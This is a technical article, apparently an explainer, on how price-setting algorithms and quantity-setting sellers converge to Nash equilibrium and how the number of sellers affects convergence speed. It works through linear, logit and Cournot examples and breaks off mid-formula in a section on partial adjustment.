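# How automated price-setting sellers reach Nash equilibrium, and how the time needed grows with the number of sellers

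## Sellers, demand and Nash equilibrium

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that the price each one charges affects how much the others sell. A duopoly is an oligopoly with two sellers. In many such markets, software now chooses the prices and revises them daily or hourly. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads as examples. Choosing the best price is difficult for these sellers because it depends on their rivals' prices, which also change in response to competitors' prices.

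In game theory, a seller's best response is the price that earns it the most in the current period, given what the others charge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of prices, one per seller, in which every price is a best response to the rest, so no seller can gain by changing its price alone. This definition doesn't explain how sellers reach those prices. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, point out that a seller with access only to its own profits cannot compute the equilibrium beforehand. It has to adjust by trial and error. The rule each seller follows and the way buyers respond to prices determine whether this process ends at the Nash equilibrium, and how much longer it takes with n sellers than with two.

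### Four models of a market

Most research on the question uses one of four models. In the linear model the products are similar but not identical, so a seller that raises its price loses some buyers and keeps others. *LEGO*, a paper on sellers that learn their demand while they compete, writes the average sales of seller i as

$$q_i = \alpha_i - \beta_i p_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \gamma_{ij}\, p_j .$$

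Here β measures how strongly the seller's own price drives buyers away, and each γ measures how many buyers the seller gains when a rival raises its price. With zero costs, the best response is $(\alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \gamma_{ij} p_j)/(2\beta_i)$, which rises linearly with rivals' prices. Choné and Linnemer (2020), in *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, trace the model to Martin Shubik and Richard Levitan, who developed it in the early 1960s for a business game. They note that Shubik scaled demand so that total sales at a given common price stay the same regardless of the number of products. In the version they prefer, which they credit to Michael Spence, each new product enlarges the market. A comparison of 2 sellers with 20 therefore depends partly on which version the modeller uses.

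The logit model starts from buyers who each choose one product or none. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, gives seller i's share of the buyers as

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}} ,$$

where $a_i$ is the quality of the product, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and μ the degree to which the products differ in buyers' eyes. As μ shrinks, nearly everyone goes to the seller with the largest gap between quality and price. Shares always lie between zero and one, so the model cannot yield the negative sales that the linear formula produces at lopsided prices. Most simulations of self-learning price-setters use a logit duopoly.

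In the model that Joseph Bertrand sketched in 1883, products are identical and the seller with the lowest price takes every buyer. If sellers have equal costs and can set any price, the only Nash price is cost, because at any higher price a seller gains by undercutting slightly. This holds for any number of sellers from two up. When prices move in coarse steps, prices above cost can also be Nash prices. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, ran a laboratory duopoly with whole-number prices from 0 to 5, no costs, and 60 simulated buyers who each pay up to 4. Sellers that tie split the buyers. If both sellers charge 3, each earns 90, but one that cuts to 2 earns 120, so 3 is not a Nash price. If both charge 2, each earns 60, and one that cuts to 1 also earns 60, so neither gains by changing its price. The Nash prices are 0, 1 and 2.

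Bertrand was reviewing an older model, which Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Cournot's sellers choose quantities, and the price p is the one at which buyers take the total. If seller i produces $x_i$ at cost $C_i(x_i)$, its profit is $p(\sum_j x_j)\,x_i - C_i(x_i)$. Shi and Zhang simulate four sellers with a price of 1 minus total output and a cost of 0.05 per unit. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 0.19 and the price is 0.24. With n sellers and the same demand and cost, each would produce 0.95/(n + 1) and the price would exceed the unit cost by that amount, so the margin shrinks gradually as sellers enter.

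### A duopoly worked through

Take two sellers, A and B, with zero costs and linear demand. In each period a seller sells

12 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price

units. If B charges r, then A's profit at price p is p × (12 + 0.8r − p). That profit is zero at p = 0 and again at p = 12 + 0.8r, and it peaks halfway between, so A's best response is 6 + 0.4r. B's best response has the same form. The two conditions hold together at only one pair of prices, where p = 6 + 0.4p, and that gives a Nash price of 10. Each seller sells 10 units and earns 100. A seller that moves alone to 9, or alone to 11, earns 99.

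A single owner of both products would charge more, because many of the buyers who leave one product when its price rises buy the other. At a common price p, each product earns p × (12 − 0.2p), which peaks at 180 when p = 30, the joint-profit price. Economists call any price above the Nash price, which is 10 here, supra-competitive. Two separate sellers have trouble staying at 30, since the best response to 30 is 18, and a seller that drops to 18 while its rival stays at 30 earns 324.

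| Price of A | Price of B | Sales of A | Sales of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 160 | 160 |
| 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 180 | 180 |
| 18 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 324 | 0 |

In the last row, the formula gives B sales of −3.6, which can only mean that B sells nothing. Choné and Linnemer confine the linear model to prices at which every seller sells something. If we work out what the underlying buyers would do once B's product drops out, A's best deviation is 22.5 and earns about 304, compared with 324 under the plain formula. A's temptation to deviate is large in both cases.

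Researchers usually report where an outcome falls between the two benchmarks. Frick calculates a "profit gain" by dividing the amount by which sellers' average profit exceeds the Nash profit by the excess they would earn at the joint-profit price. For A and B, this is (average profit − 100)/80. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses a collusion index with the same endpoints, 0% at Nash and 100% at full collusion. Neither index measures price. In the worked duopoly, a common price of 20 is halfway between the benchmark prices of 10 and 30, but the profit gain is 75% because profit rises more slowly near its peak.

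The Nash price also depends on whether the sellers set prices or quantities. If A and B face the same buyers but set quantities, as in Cournot's model, the equilibrium price is about 21.4 and each earns about 165. A price of 20 is therefore well above the Nash price when sellers set prices, but slightly below it when they set quantities.

The example also can't be extended to more sellers by simply adding a term for each. With three sellers and a coefficient of 0.8 on each rival's price, demand at a common price p would be 12 + 0.6p, so buyers would want more as everyone charged more. Models with many sellers therefore have to shrink the effect of each rival's price as n grows. They commonly assume own-price dominance, which means that a seller's demand responds more to its own price than to all rivals' prices together. This condition also affects whether best responses converge.

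### One period or many

So far A and B have met only once. If they meet again every period, a strategy becomes a plan that can depend on everything that has happened, and many more outcomes are equilibria. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose both charge 30, and both plan to charge 10 for ever once either has deviated. Staying at 30 is worth 180/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth 324 now and 100 in every later period, or 324 + 100δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as profitable as deviating if δ is 9/14 (about 0.64) or more. The threat is credible, meaning that it is rational to carry out, because when both charge 10, each is playing a best response to the other.

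Sustaining a common price of 20 takes less patience. The best deviation is 14, which earns 196, and the same comparison requires only δ ≥ 0.375. As the common price falls towards 10, the required patience falls to zero, so even very impatient sellers can sustain some price above Nash. More generally, the folk theorem establishes that repeated games have many equilibria of this kind. Normann and colleagues calculate that sustaining the price of 4 in their laboratory market requires δ ≥ 1/3 if punishment lasts for ever and δ ≥ 2/3 if it lasts one period. Their participants faced a 95% chance that each period would lead to another.

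These thresholds rule out little in practice, because δ applies per period and pricing software uses short periods. Frick calculates that a seemingly patient discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour compounds to roughly 10⁻⁷⁷ over a year. A seller that reprices every hour and discounts at an ordinary interest rate has a δ so close to 1 that the folk theorem allows a huge range of equilibrium prices. Theory alone does not determine which of these prices a given program will reach.

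Sellers can earn more than at Nash even without threats. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller always draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other learns its best response. Both earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue, although the one-period equilibrium leaves them almost no revenue. A milder version occurs in the worked duopoly. If A commits to 12.35 and B answers with its best response of 10.94, they earn about 104 and 120, both more than at Nash. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues called their case collusion, but Hartline objects that collusion requires two colluding sellers, and that the seller learning to best respond is behaving as a competitive seller should.

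According to Hartline, economists unambiguously define competitive prices as those of an equilibrium of the one-period game. Any other equilibrium of the repeated game is non-competitive, whether or not threats sustain it. Work on convergence follows the same convention. *LEGO* defines its target by a single period of trade, and "convergence to Nash" nearly always means convergence to a one-period equilibrium. The wording can still mislead. Frick describes some simulated sellers as holding high prices that are mutual best responses, which is correct only in the repeated game, where the sellers have learned to punish deviations.

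### Four measures of time

Papers measure how fast sellers converge in different units. Some count rounds, in which every seller updates its price once. Others count individual price changes, so a round with n sellers counts as n. If a market settles in ten rounds whatever its size, it takes 20 price changes with two sellers and 10,000 with a thousand. The time to converge therefore does not depend on n when measured in rounds, but grows in proportion to n when measured in price changes.

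Time can be counted in rounds or price changes when sellers already know how buyers respond, but when a seller has to learn this from its sales, time should be counted in periods. A period is an interval of trade that yields one observation of sales or profit, and a single useful price update may take hundreds of them. Frick notes that buyers need time to react to a new price before the resulting profit is informative, so real periods have a minimum length. Frick's simulated sellers reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, which is nearly six years at one period an hour. The earlier algorithms that Frick compares them with needed about a million periods, or 114 years at the same rate.

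Computing time is a separate measure. Normann and colleagues trained their pricing algorithm against copies of itself in a simulated market, then froze what it had learned before having it compete with people. The simulated periods used processor time but sacrificed no sales. Frick observes that some learning algorithms run faster per step but need far more data to learn a good policy. This is a disadvantage for a seller whose data arrive one period at a time.

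Hartline reviews a well-known result that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time in every two-player game, so no simple learning rule can reach one quickly in every game either. But the result concerns the worst case over arbitrary tables of payoffs. Pricing games have far more structure, and in the worked duopoly, finding the equilibrium took one line of algebra.

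### Latest prices and average prices

Suppose A and B both charge 8 in odd periods and 12 in even ones. Their average price converges to 10, the Nash price, and their average profit to 99.2, close to the Nash profit of 100. But their actual prices keep alternating between 8 and 12, so they never converge.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how common it is for average play to converge when actual play does not. Under a no-regret rule, a player's average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero. When two players with exactly opposed interests both use such rules, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but under many standard rules their actual play cycles or becomes chaotic. In pricing games, even the averages are not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in general, because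 sellers' interests are not exactly opposed. For example, A and B both gain if both raise their prices from 10. Hartline gives an example in which two players of a modified rock-paper-scissors take turns best responding to each other. They repeat the same six pairs of moves forever, so their play never settles, although the long-run frequency of each pair converges to one sixth.

Definitions of convergence for the latest prices also differ in strictness. Cai and colleagues require play to be close to equilibrium at every date, within a margin that shrinks over time. They note that a guarantee for one date fixed in advance would be too easy to meet, because a player could run any no-regret rule until the day before and then play the average of its earlier choices. Shi and Zhang use a weaker definition, which allows large departures from equilibrium as long as they take up a share of all periods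 that shrinks toward zero.

Many simulation studies define "convergence" without reference to Nash prices. In the best-known experiments with learning algorithms, Calvano and colleagues (2020) counted a run as converged once neither seller's preferred price, after any combination of past prices, had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. Two sellers fixed at a price of 30 would meet this criterion, as would two fixed at 10.

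## Simultaneous best responses in price

The simplest automated seller knows its own demand curve, reads its rivals' latest prices and charges the best response to them. Suppose all n sellers do this simultaneously in every round. If demand is linear, each new price is a constant plus a weighted sum of the rivals' latest prices, so a few lines of algebra give the whole path of prices.

### The contraction factor

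Take the linear model with identical sellers, each with unit cost c and sales of

$$q_i = a - b\,p_i + d\sum_{j \neq i} p_j ,$$

with b and d positive. If seller i raises its price slightly, it earns more on each of the $q_i$ units it still sells, but it loses the margin $p_i - c$ on the buyers who leave. Profit peaks where the two effects balance, at $q_i = b(p_i - c)$. Solving for the price gives the update

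$$p_i = \frac{a + bc + d\sum_{j \neq i} p_j}{2b} .$$

The Nash price p* satisfies the same equation with p* in place of every price. Subtracting one equation from the other removes a and c:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} - p^* = \frac{d}{2b}\sum_{j \neq i}(p_j - p^*) .$$

If every rival's price is within E of p*, the seller's new price is within (n − 1)d/(2b) times E of p*. When this contraction factor, (n − 1)d/(2b), is below 1, the largest error shrinks by at least that factor in every round, whatever the starting prices. The Nash equilibrium is then also unique, because a round would have to bring two equilibria closer together and also leave both unchanged, which is impossible. Costs and base demand affect where the equilibrium lies but not the contraction factor.

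Own-price dominance means that (n − 1)d is less than b, so the contraction factor, (n − 1)d/(2b), is below 1/2. Each round therefore at least halves the largest error, and ten rounds cut it more than a thousandfold for any n. The 2 in the denominator reflects how a seller with linear demand responds when rivals raise their prices. It raises its own price by only half the amount that would keep its sales unchanged, so it sells more.

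In the worked duopoly, a is 12, b is 1, d is 0.8 and c is 0, so each round multiplies the error by 0.4. If both sellers start at a price of 0, their prices rise to 6, 8.4, 9.36 and 9.744, approaching the equilibrium price of 10. The error falls from 10 to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64, and after eight rounds the price is 9.993.

Each seller wrongly expects its rival's price to stay the same. It picks 6 as the best answer to a rival charging 0, but the rival moves to 6 as well. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, complain that the best-response model "attributes extreme foolishness to the players", whose forecasts can be wrong in regular and predictable ways. That is a fair objection to it as a model of people, but in this market the mistakes soon stop mattering. The forecasts miss by 6, then 2.4, then 0.96, and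 by not anticipating its rival's move each seller forgoes a profit of 5.76 in the first round and 0.92 in the second.

Sellers that start at different prices converge in the same way, while the price gap between any two identical sellers shrinks to d/(2b) of its size each round and changes sign. The sign changes because the seller with the lower price is responding to a rival with a higher price, and so sets the higher price in the next round. In a large market where each rival has little effect, these gaps nearly disappear after one round, and the sellers then move towards equilibrium together.

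Small pricing mistakes do not build up. If every seller misses its best response by up to e in each round, and the contraction factor is L, prices end up within e/(1 − L) of equilibrium. Under own-price dominance, L is at most 1/2, so this bound is at most 2e. With L = 0.95, it is 20e. *Online Price Competition under Generalized Linear Demands* (Bracale, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to keep estimation errors from growing from round to round. It also matters when sellers have to learn their demand, as in *LEGO*.

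### Rounds and price changes as sellers are added

How the time needed grows with n depends on how d changes with n, since both appear in the factor (n − 1)d/(2b). Suppose first that the total cross-price effect stays at 0.8 and the rivals share it equally. Each rival's price then has a coefficient of 0.8/(n − 1), and a seller's best response is 6 plus 0.4 times the average rival price. The Nash price is still 10 and the factor is still 0.4. Prices that start at 0 come within 0.01 of equilibrium in eight rounds, whether there are 2 sellers or 1,000. That takes 16 price changes in the small market and 8,000 in the large one.

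Now suppose that b = 1 and d = 0.1 at every market size, so each new seller adds its full effect. The factor becomes (n − 1)/20. The table gives the number of rounds needed to cut the error at least a thousandfold when all sellers start from the same price.

| Sellers | Factor, shared effect of 0.8 | Rounds | Price changes | Factor, 0.1 per rival | Rounds | Price changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
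| 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 0.05 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 80 | 0.45 | 9 | 90 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 8 | 120 | 0.70 | 20 | 300 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 160 | 0.95 | 135 | 2,700 |
| 21 | 0.4 | 8 | 168 | 1.00 | never | – |

The Nash price grows without bound as the factor approaches 1. With a = 12 and no costs, the Nash price under full effects is about 6.3 for 2 sellers, 10.9 for 10 and 120 for 20. With 21 sellers, the best response to a common price p is p + 6, so prices rise by 6 every round and there is no Nash price.

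Own-price dominance fails with more than 10 sellers, and with more than 11 the formula has the same flaw as the duopoly example when a third seller is added. The figure of 135 rounds for 20 sellers is therefore correct for the formula but probably doesn't describe any real market.

Deriving the demand curve from what buyers will pay avoids the problem. Suppose that each extra unit of a product on the market lowers the price buyers will pay for it by 1 and for every other product by 0.5. Solving for sales as a function of prices gives a linear demand curve in which the ratio of the total cross-price effect to the own-price effect is (n − 1)/n. The contraction factor is half of that, which is 0.25 with 2 sellers, 0.45 with 10 and 0.4995 with 1,000. Reducing the distance to equilibrium by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes 5, 9 and 10 rounds respectively. Adding sellers slows convergence, but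 the number of rounds never exceeds 10, so for large n the total number of price changes grows in proportion to n.

### Unequal sellers and complementary products

Real sellers differ in size, and some products are complements, such as printers and ink, where a higher price for one reduces sales of the other. Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, allow for both. Seller i has its own slope $b_i$, and rival j's price affects its sales by $d_{ij}$, which may be positive or negative and need not equal $d_{ji}$. Their condition, two-sided diagonal dominance, is that for some m below 1 and every seller i,

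$$\sum_{j \neq i}|d_{ij}| \le m\,b_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j \neq i}|d_{ji}| \le m\,b_i .$$

The left-hand condition is own-price dominance with signs ignored. It limits how much rivals' prices affect seller i, while the right-hand condition limits how much seller i's price affects its rivals. Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one Nash equilibrium exists when both conditions hold. They add that sellers can reach it without computing best responses. If each seller repeatedly moves its price in the direction that raises its own revenue, known results on learning in games imply that prices converge to the equilibrium.

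For best responses the left-hand condition is enough. The earlier argument carries over with absolute values and gives a contraction factor of at most m/2. It would even work for any m below 2, which is why the market with 0.1 per rival still converges between 11 and 20 sellers. With complements, prices may overshoot the equilibrium and approach it from alternate sides. (Sellers that set quantities have the same tendency to overshoot, and with them it can prevent convergence altogether.)

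Without the right-hand condition, there may be no joint-profit price to compare the Nash price with. In one example, a hub product priced at p has sales of 12 − p, and ten other products each have sales of 12 minus their own price plus 0.9 times the hub's price. Best responses settle in two rounds, at 6 for the hub and 8.7 for the rest. But if a single owner charged x for each of the ten products and 4.5x for the hub, the linear formula would give ever higher profit as x rose, even though the hub's sales would be negative, so no joint-profit price exists. Chen and colleagues show that the limit on m cannot be relaxed, because at any value of m from 1 upwards, some markets that meet the two inequalities have unbounded joint revenue.

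The same m limits how much the sellers lose by competing. Chen and colleagues prove that revenue at the Nash equilibrium is at least 4(1 − m)/(2 − m)² of the joint maximum, and that identical sellers with equal cross-effects earn exactly this share. In the duopoly example, m is 0.8 and the formula gives 5/9, which matches the profits of 100 at equilibrium and 180 at the joint maximum. As m approaches 1, the share falls towards zero, while the contraction factor only approaches 1/2. Competition can therefore cost sellers nearly all of the joint profit even when best responses converge within about ten rounds.

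### Curved demand

Halving the error in each round is a property of linear demand. *Revenue Maximization Under Sequential Price Competition* (Bracale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) models sales as a curved, rather than linear, function of the same weighted sum of prices. The contraction factor is then the ratio of cross-price to own-price effects multiplied by a number that depends on the curve's shape. For a straight line, that number is 1/2.

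If sales fall exponentially with the seller's own price, the number is 0. A rival's price increase then multiplies the seller's sales by the same amount at every price, so the seller's best price does not change, and the market reaches equilibrium in one round. If sales equal the fourth root of a linear expression, the number is 4/5. With a cross-price ratio of 0.8, as in the worked duopoly, the contraction factor becomes 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, and cutting the distance to equilibrium a thousandfold takes 16 rounds instead of 8.

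Bracale and colleagues show that the number stays below 1 for a broad family of curves that includes every concave and every log-concave function (one whose logarithm is concave). Own-price dominance then still guarantees convergence, but the error may shrink by much less than half per round. Their proof that an equilibrium exists rests on a separate assumption, that each seller's revenue is a strongly concave function of its own price. This rules out a second revenue peak, which could make a seller jump to a distant price after a rival's small price change. The contraction then ensures that the equilibrium is unique.

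### Prices that rise together

Another line of work assumes less about the size of cross-price effects and more about their direction. A pricing game is supermodular if a higher price from any rival makes it more profitable for a seller to raise its own:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi_i}{\partial p_i\,\partial p_j} \ge 0 ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is seller i's profit. With linear demand this derivative equals d, so the condition holds whenever the products are substitutes. Milgrom and Roberts credit this case to Donald Topkis, who analysed it in 1979 for prices confined to a fixed interval.

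The worked duopoly shows how the condition produces convergence. Suppose both prices must lie between 0 and 12. The best responses to those limits are 6 and 10.8, so after one round both prices lie between 6 and 10.8. A second round narrows the range to 8.4–10.32, and a third to 9.36–10.128. Wherever the sellers start in the original range, their prices stay within these limits, which converge to 10.

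In any supermodular game, the lower path rises to the smallest Nash equilibrium and the upper path falls to the largest. At least one equilibrium therefore exists, and if there is only one, sellers reach it from any starting prices. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, survey these results and note that they hold for many adjustment rules besides best responses. Milgrom and Roberts include any rule under which a seller, given enough time, stops choosing prices that some other price would have beaten against everything in the range of rivals' recent play. Sellers may therefore use different rules and update at different times, which is closer to a real market than n identical programs updating simultaneously.

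When several equilibria exist, the two paths converge to different ones, and the theory shows only that prices end up somewhere between them. Prices may never settle. For example, two sellers may each do best by charging a low price when the other's price is low and a high price when it is high. If one starts low and the other high, each copies the other's last price, so they swap prices in every round forever.

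Uniqueness therefore needs a separate argument, which again depends on the size of the cross-effects. Milgrom and Roberts show that a version of diagonal dominance, applied to the logarithm of profit, holds for logit demand and for constant-elasticity (CES) demand, in which buyers switch between products according to the ratio of their prices. Taking logarithms also lets the theory cover these markets, because it can make a game supermodular without changing which price is best. It does so when a seller's demand becomes less sensitive to its own price, in percentage terms, as rivals raise theirs.

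The theory does not apply to complementary products, because a seller then cuts its price when the other raises its own. Vives and Vravosinos caution that some price games with substitutes are not supermodular either. The range of possible prices narrows in every round, but supermodularity alone does not guarantee a minimum speed.

### Logit demand

In *Linear Convergence of Tatônnement in a Bertrand Oligopoly*, Gallego, Huh and colleagues (2006) proved a convergence rate for simultaneous best responses in price under a family of demand curves that includes the logit. They knew of no earlier proof of such a rate for price competition. In their model, each product has an attraction that falls as its price rises. Its share of buyers is its attraction divided by the sum of all products' attractions and a constant representing buyers who purchase nothing. Attraction must not become less sensitive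 to price as the price rises, and unit costs must not fall as sales rise. With some further limits on costs, they proved that a unique equilibrium exists and that simultaneous best responses converge to it from any starting prices, with the error shrinking by at least a fixed proportion each round.

The proof tracks attractions instead of prices. When rivals become more attractive, a seller cuts its price and becomes more attractive too, but by a smaller proportion. If all sellers' attractions are at most 1.5 times their equilibrium values, then after one round they are at most some smaller multiple. Similarly, if they are all at least some fraction of their equilibrium values, then after one round they are at least some larger fraction. *Market Dynamics of Best-Response with Lookahead* (2016) applies this kind of argument more generally, to update rules under which a seller's price rises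 with its rivals' prices, but by a smaller proportion. Prices then converge at an exponential rate, even if sellers switch among several such rules, as long as the rules share an equilibrium and a common bound on the contraction factor. Simultaneous best responses qualify when buyers have CES preferences and the products are substitutes.

The limits on costs and demand matter most when everyone has to buy something. Suppose such a market has two sellers, and each seller's attraction falls by η percent for each 1 percent increase in its price. If they charge the same price, a seller that raises its price by 1 percent loses only about η/2 percent of its buyers. When η is 2 or less, raising the price always increases profit, so no equilibrium exists.

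Gallego and colleagues prove that a contraction factor below 1 exists, but they give no formula for it in terms of n. For the logit it is easy to work out. A seller with share s of all potential buyers sets its margin at μ/(1 − s), where μ is the degree of product differentiation. If all its rivals raise their prices by a small amount, differentiating this condition shows that the seller raises its own price by

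$$s \times \frac{\text{rivals' combined share}}{1 - s}$$

times as much, which is never more than s. With n identical sellers, the contraction factor near equilibrium is therefore at most 1/n.

Adding sellers thus reduces the number of rounds needed to converge. If quality is 2, unit cost 1, the appeal of buying nothing 0 and μ 0.25, each round close to equilibrium multiplies the error by about 0.42 with 2 sellers, 0.1 with 10 and 0.001 with 1,000. Cutting the error a thousandfold therefore takes 8 rounds with 2 sellers, 3 with 10 and 1 with 1,000. The number of price changes still rises, from 16 to 30 to 1,000, because every seller has to move at least once. Far from equilibrium the process can be slower, since a seller whose rivals all charge very high prices has a large share and follows their prices more closely. Convergence is fast with many sellers for the same reason as with exponential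 demand. A seller with a tiny share faces a demand curve that is almost exactly exponential, so its best price hardly depends on any rival's price.

Linear and logit demand therefore lead to different predictions for large markets. With 1,000 sellers, each seller moves its price by 0.4 for every unit change in its rivals' average price under the linear model with a shared effect of 0.8, but by only about 0.001 under the logit. Vives and Vravosinos report that Amiti and colleagues (2019) found a pattern closer to the logit in Belgian manufacturing, where large firms respond strongly to competitors' prices and small firms do not respond at all. If this pattern holds in online markets with many small sellers, best responses there should converge in fewer rounds than the linear model predicts.

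## Quantity-setting sellers and the order of moves

In a linear market with own-price dominance, simultaneous best responses in price converge for any number of sellers. When sellers choose quantities instead, as in Cournot's model, and all best respond at once, two sellers reach the Nash equilibrium, three oscillate around it forever, and four or more move away from it. An airline deciding how many seats to release, or a power company scheduling tomorrow's output, is in roughly the position of Cournot's sellers.

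### Why the number of sellers matters

Suppose the products are identical, the price is A minus total output, and each unit costs c. Seller i then earns the most by producing

$$q_i = \frac{A - c - \sum_{j \neq i} q_j}{2} ,$$

or nothing if this is negative. For each extra unit that its rivals produce, the seller cuts its own output by half a unit. At the Nash equilibrium every seller produces (A − c)/(n + 1). If all n sellers start at e above that level, each one's rivals together produce (n − 1)e too much, and it responds by dropping to (n − 1)e/2 below equilibrium. A round therefore multiplies a common error by −(n − 1)/2.

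With two sellers, this factor is −1/2, so they overshoot the equilibrium in every round but halve their distance from it. With three, the factor is −1, so the error changes sign each round and never shrinks. With four, it is −3/2, so each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last.

Economists call this the Theocharis problem, after Reghinos Theocharis, who published it in 1960. Tord Palander had found it earlier. According to Puu (2008), he presented much of the argument at a Cowles Commission conference in 1936, and wrote that with three competitors "there remains an endless oscillation".

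With equal costs, the gap between any two sellers' outputs halves in every round. Four sellers therefore become more alike, but their average output swings more and more widely unless their total output starts exactly at its equilibrium level. With A = 20 and no costs, for example, the equilibrium output is 4 each, and sellers that start at 2, 3, 5 and 6 converge to it because their total is already 16. Any disturbance to the total restarts the swings.

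### Cycles that repeat every second round

The swings cannot grow for ever, because no seller can produce less than zero. If the same four sellers each start at 4.1, their individual outputs go to 3.85, 4.225 and 3.66, and by the ninth round they have fallen to 0.16. The next outputs are 9.77 and 0, and from then on all four sellers alternate between 10 and 0. When each produces 10, the total of 40 is twice what buyers would take even if it were free, and when each produces 0 there is nothing to sell, so no seller earns anything in the cycle. At the Nash equilibrium each would have earned 16 per round.

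Palander and Theocharis considered only small departures from equilibrium, where the floor at zero has no effect. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, took the floor into account and found cases in which outputs repeat every second round, but left open whether outputs could also follow longer cycles or no pattern at all. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, proved that with a linear price, constant unit costs that may differ between sellers, and no negative outputs, simultaneous best responses always end at a Nash equilibrium or in a two-period cycle.

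The proof uses the fact that best responses reverse the order of outputs each round. If every seller produces at least as much in round A as in round B, then every seller produces no more in the round after A than in the round after B. The order flips back one round later, so the original ranking returns every second round. Liu and colleagues replace the sellers that never stop producing with identical sellers at their average cost, and show that some two rounds an even number apart can then always be ranked this way. Outputs taken at that interval therefore only rise or only fall, and because they are bounded, they converge, which leaves a repeating cycle. In any such cycle, the round after the one with the lowest outputs must have the highest, and the round after that must have the lowest again, so outputs repeat every two rounds.

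The cycles take three forms. In the first, all the sellers stop producing every second round, as in the example. In the second, one or two low-cost sellers produce in every round while the others start and stop. In the third, exactly three sellers produce in every round, and their outputs rise and fall by the same amount.

The same market can also have both a stable equilibrium and a cycle, and the starting outputs determine which one the sellers reach. Suppose A is 20, one seller has no costs, and five others have a unit cost of 11. If the low-cost seller starts with an output of 9 and the others start at zero, it moves to 10. The price is then 10, which is below the others' unit cost, so they stay out for good, and this is the Nash equilibrium. If all six start at zero, the low-cost seller jumps to 10 and the others to 4.5 each. With that much output on the market, all six then cut back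 to zero, and the cycle repeats.

### Why prices behave differently

With substitute products, best responses slope up in prices but down in quantities. An error in prices therefore keeps the same sign from round to round. When outputs are too high, all sellers cut output at the same time in response to the same excess, and their combined cut is far too large.

The failure to converge depends on the size of the slope as well as its negative sign, since a factor of −0.4 gives convergence as fast as one of 0.4. When products are identical, a rival's unit lowers the price as much as the seller's own unit does. Each rival therefore has an effect of −1/2 on the seller's best quantity, however many rivals there are, and the combined effect grows without limit as rivals are added. In price competition, own-price dominance limits the combined effect of all rivals to 1/2.

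With the same buyers, sellers can converge when they set prices but fail to when they set quantities. In the earlier market, where an extra unit of a product lowers its own price by 1 and every other product's price by 0.5, sellers that set prices converge whatever their number. If they set quantities, the factor is −(n − 1)/4. Two sellers then converge as fast as they would by setting prices, but the factor is −1 with five sellers and −2.25 with ten. Because the products are only partly interchangeable, convergence first fails at five sellers instead of the three it would take if they were fully interchangeable.

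Cournot's sellers have an equilibrium for every n, unlike the 21 price-setting sellers with full cross-effects, but they can't reach it through this process.

The convergence results depend heavily on the assumption that the price line is straight and unit costs are constant. *The Stability of the Cournot Oligopoly Solution* (Fisher, 1961) studies what happens when marginal cost rises with output, which makes sellers respond less to one another. *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (Villena and Araneda, 2018) shows that if a seller's cost includes a term $d q_i^2$, best responses converge when d is above (n − 3)/2. This condition is demanding, since with ten sellers marginal cost has to rise by more than 7 for each extra unit, in a market where that unit lowers the price by 1.

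A different demand curve helps stability more. Li (2021), in *Stability analysis of heterogeneous oligopoly games of increasing players with quadratic costs*, assumes that the price is 1 divided by total output and that cost rises with the square of a seller's output. One seller moves its output in the direction that raises its profit, a second best responds, and a third moves part of the way to its best response. Li proves that adding the third seller makes the market more stable, so the first can adjust about a quarter faster without upsetting the equilibrium. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) had already reported that adding sellers can widen the range of stable markets if their rules differ.

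In Li's market, though, sellers can converge without a mixture of rules. If n identical sellers all best respond simultaneously, differentiating the best response at equilibrium shows that each round multiplies a small common error by −(n − 2)/(n + 2). This factor never reaches −1, so the sellers converge from any starting point near equilibrium. Cutting a common error a thousandfold takes 18 rounds with 10 sellers and 173 with 100. The Theocharis threshold is thus a property of linear demand with constant costs, and the slowdown from adding sellers may be the more general problem.

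Not every seller counts towards the threshold. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) models a market where some sellers best respond and others go straight to the Nash output, and recovers the threshold of three as a special case. If only m sellers best respond and the rest hold their Nash outputs, the factor is −(m − 1)/2, so even a large market converges if only two of its sellers best respond.

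### Moving part of the way

Fisher's other remedy was slower adjustment. Suppose each seller moves only a fraction λ of the way from its current output to its best response. Agiza, Bischi and Kopel (1999), in *Multistability in a dynamic Cournot game with three oligopolists*, interpret λ as a measure of inertia, or of how much a seller trusts its own forecast of what rivals will do.

A round now multiplies the common error by

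$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{n+1}{2} ,$$

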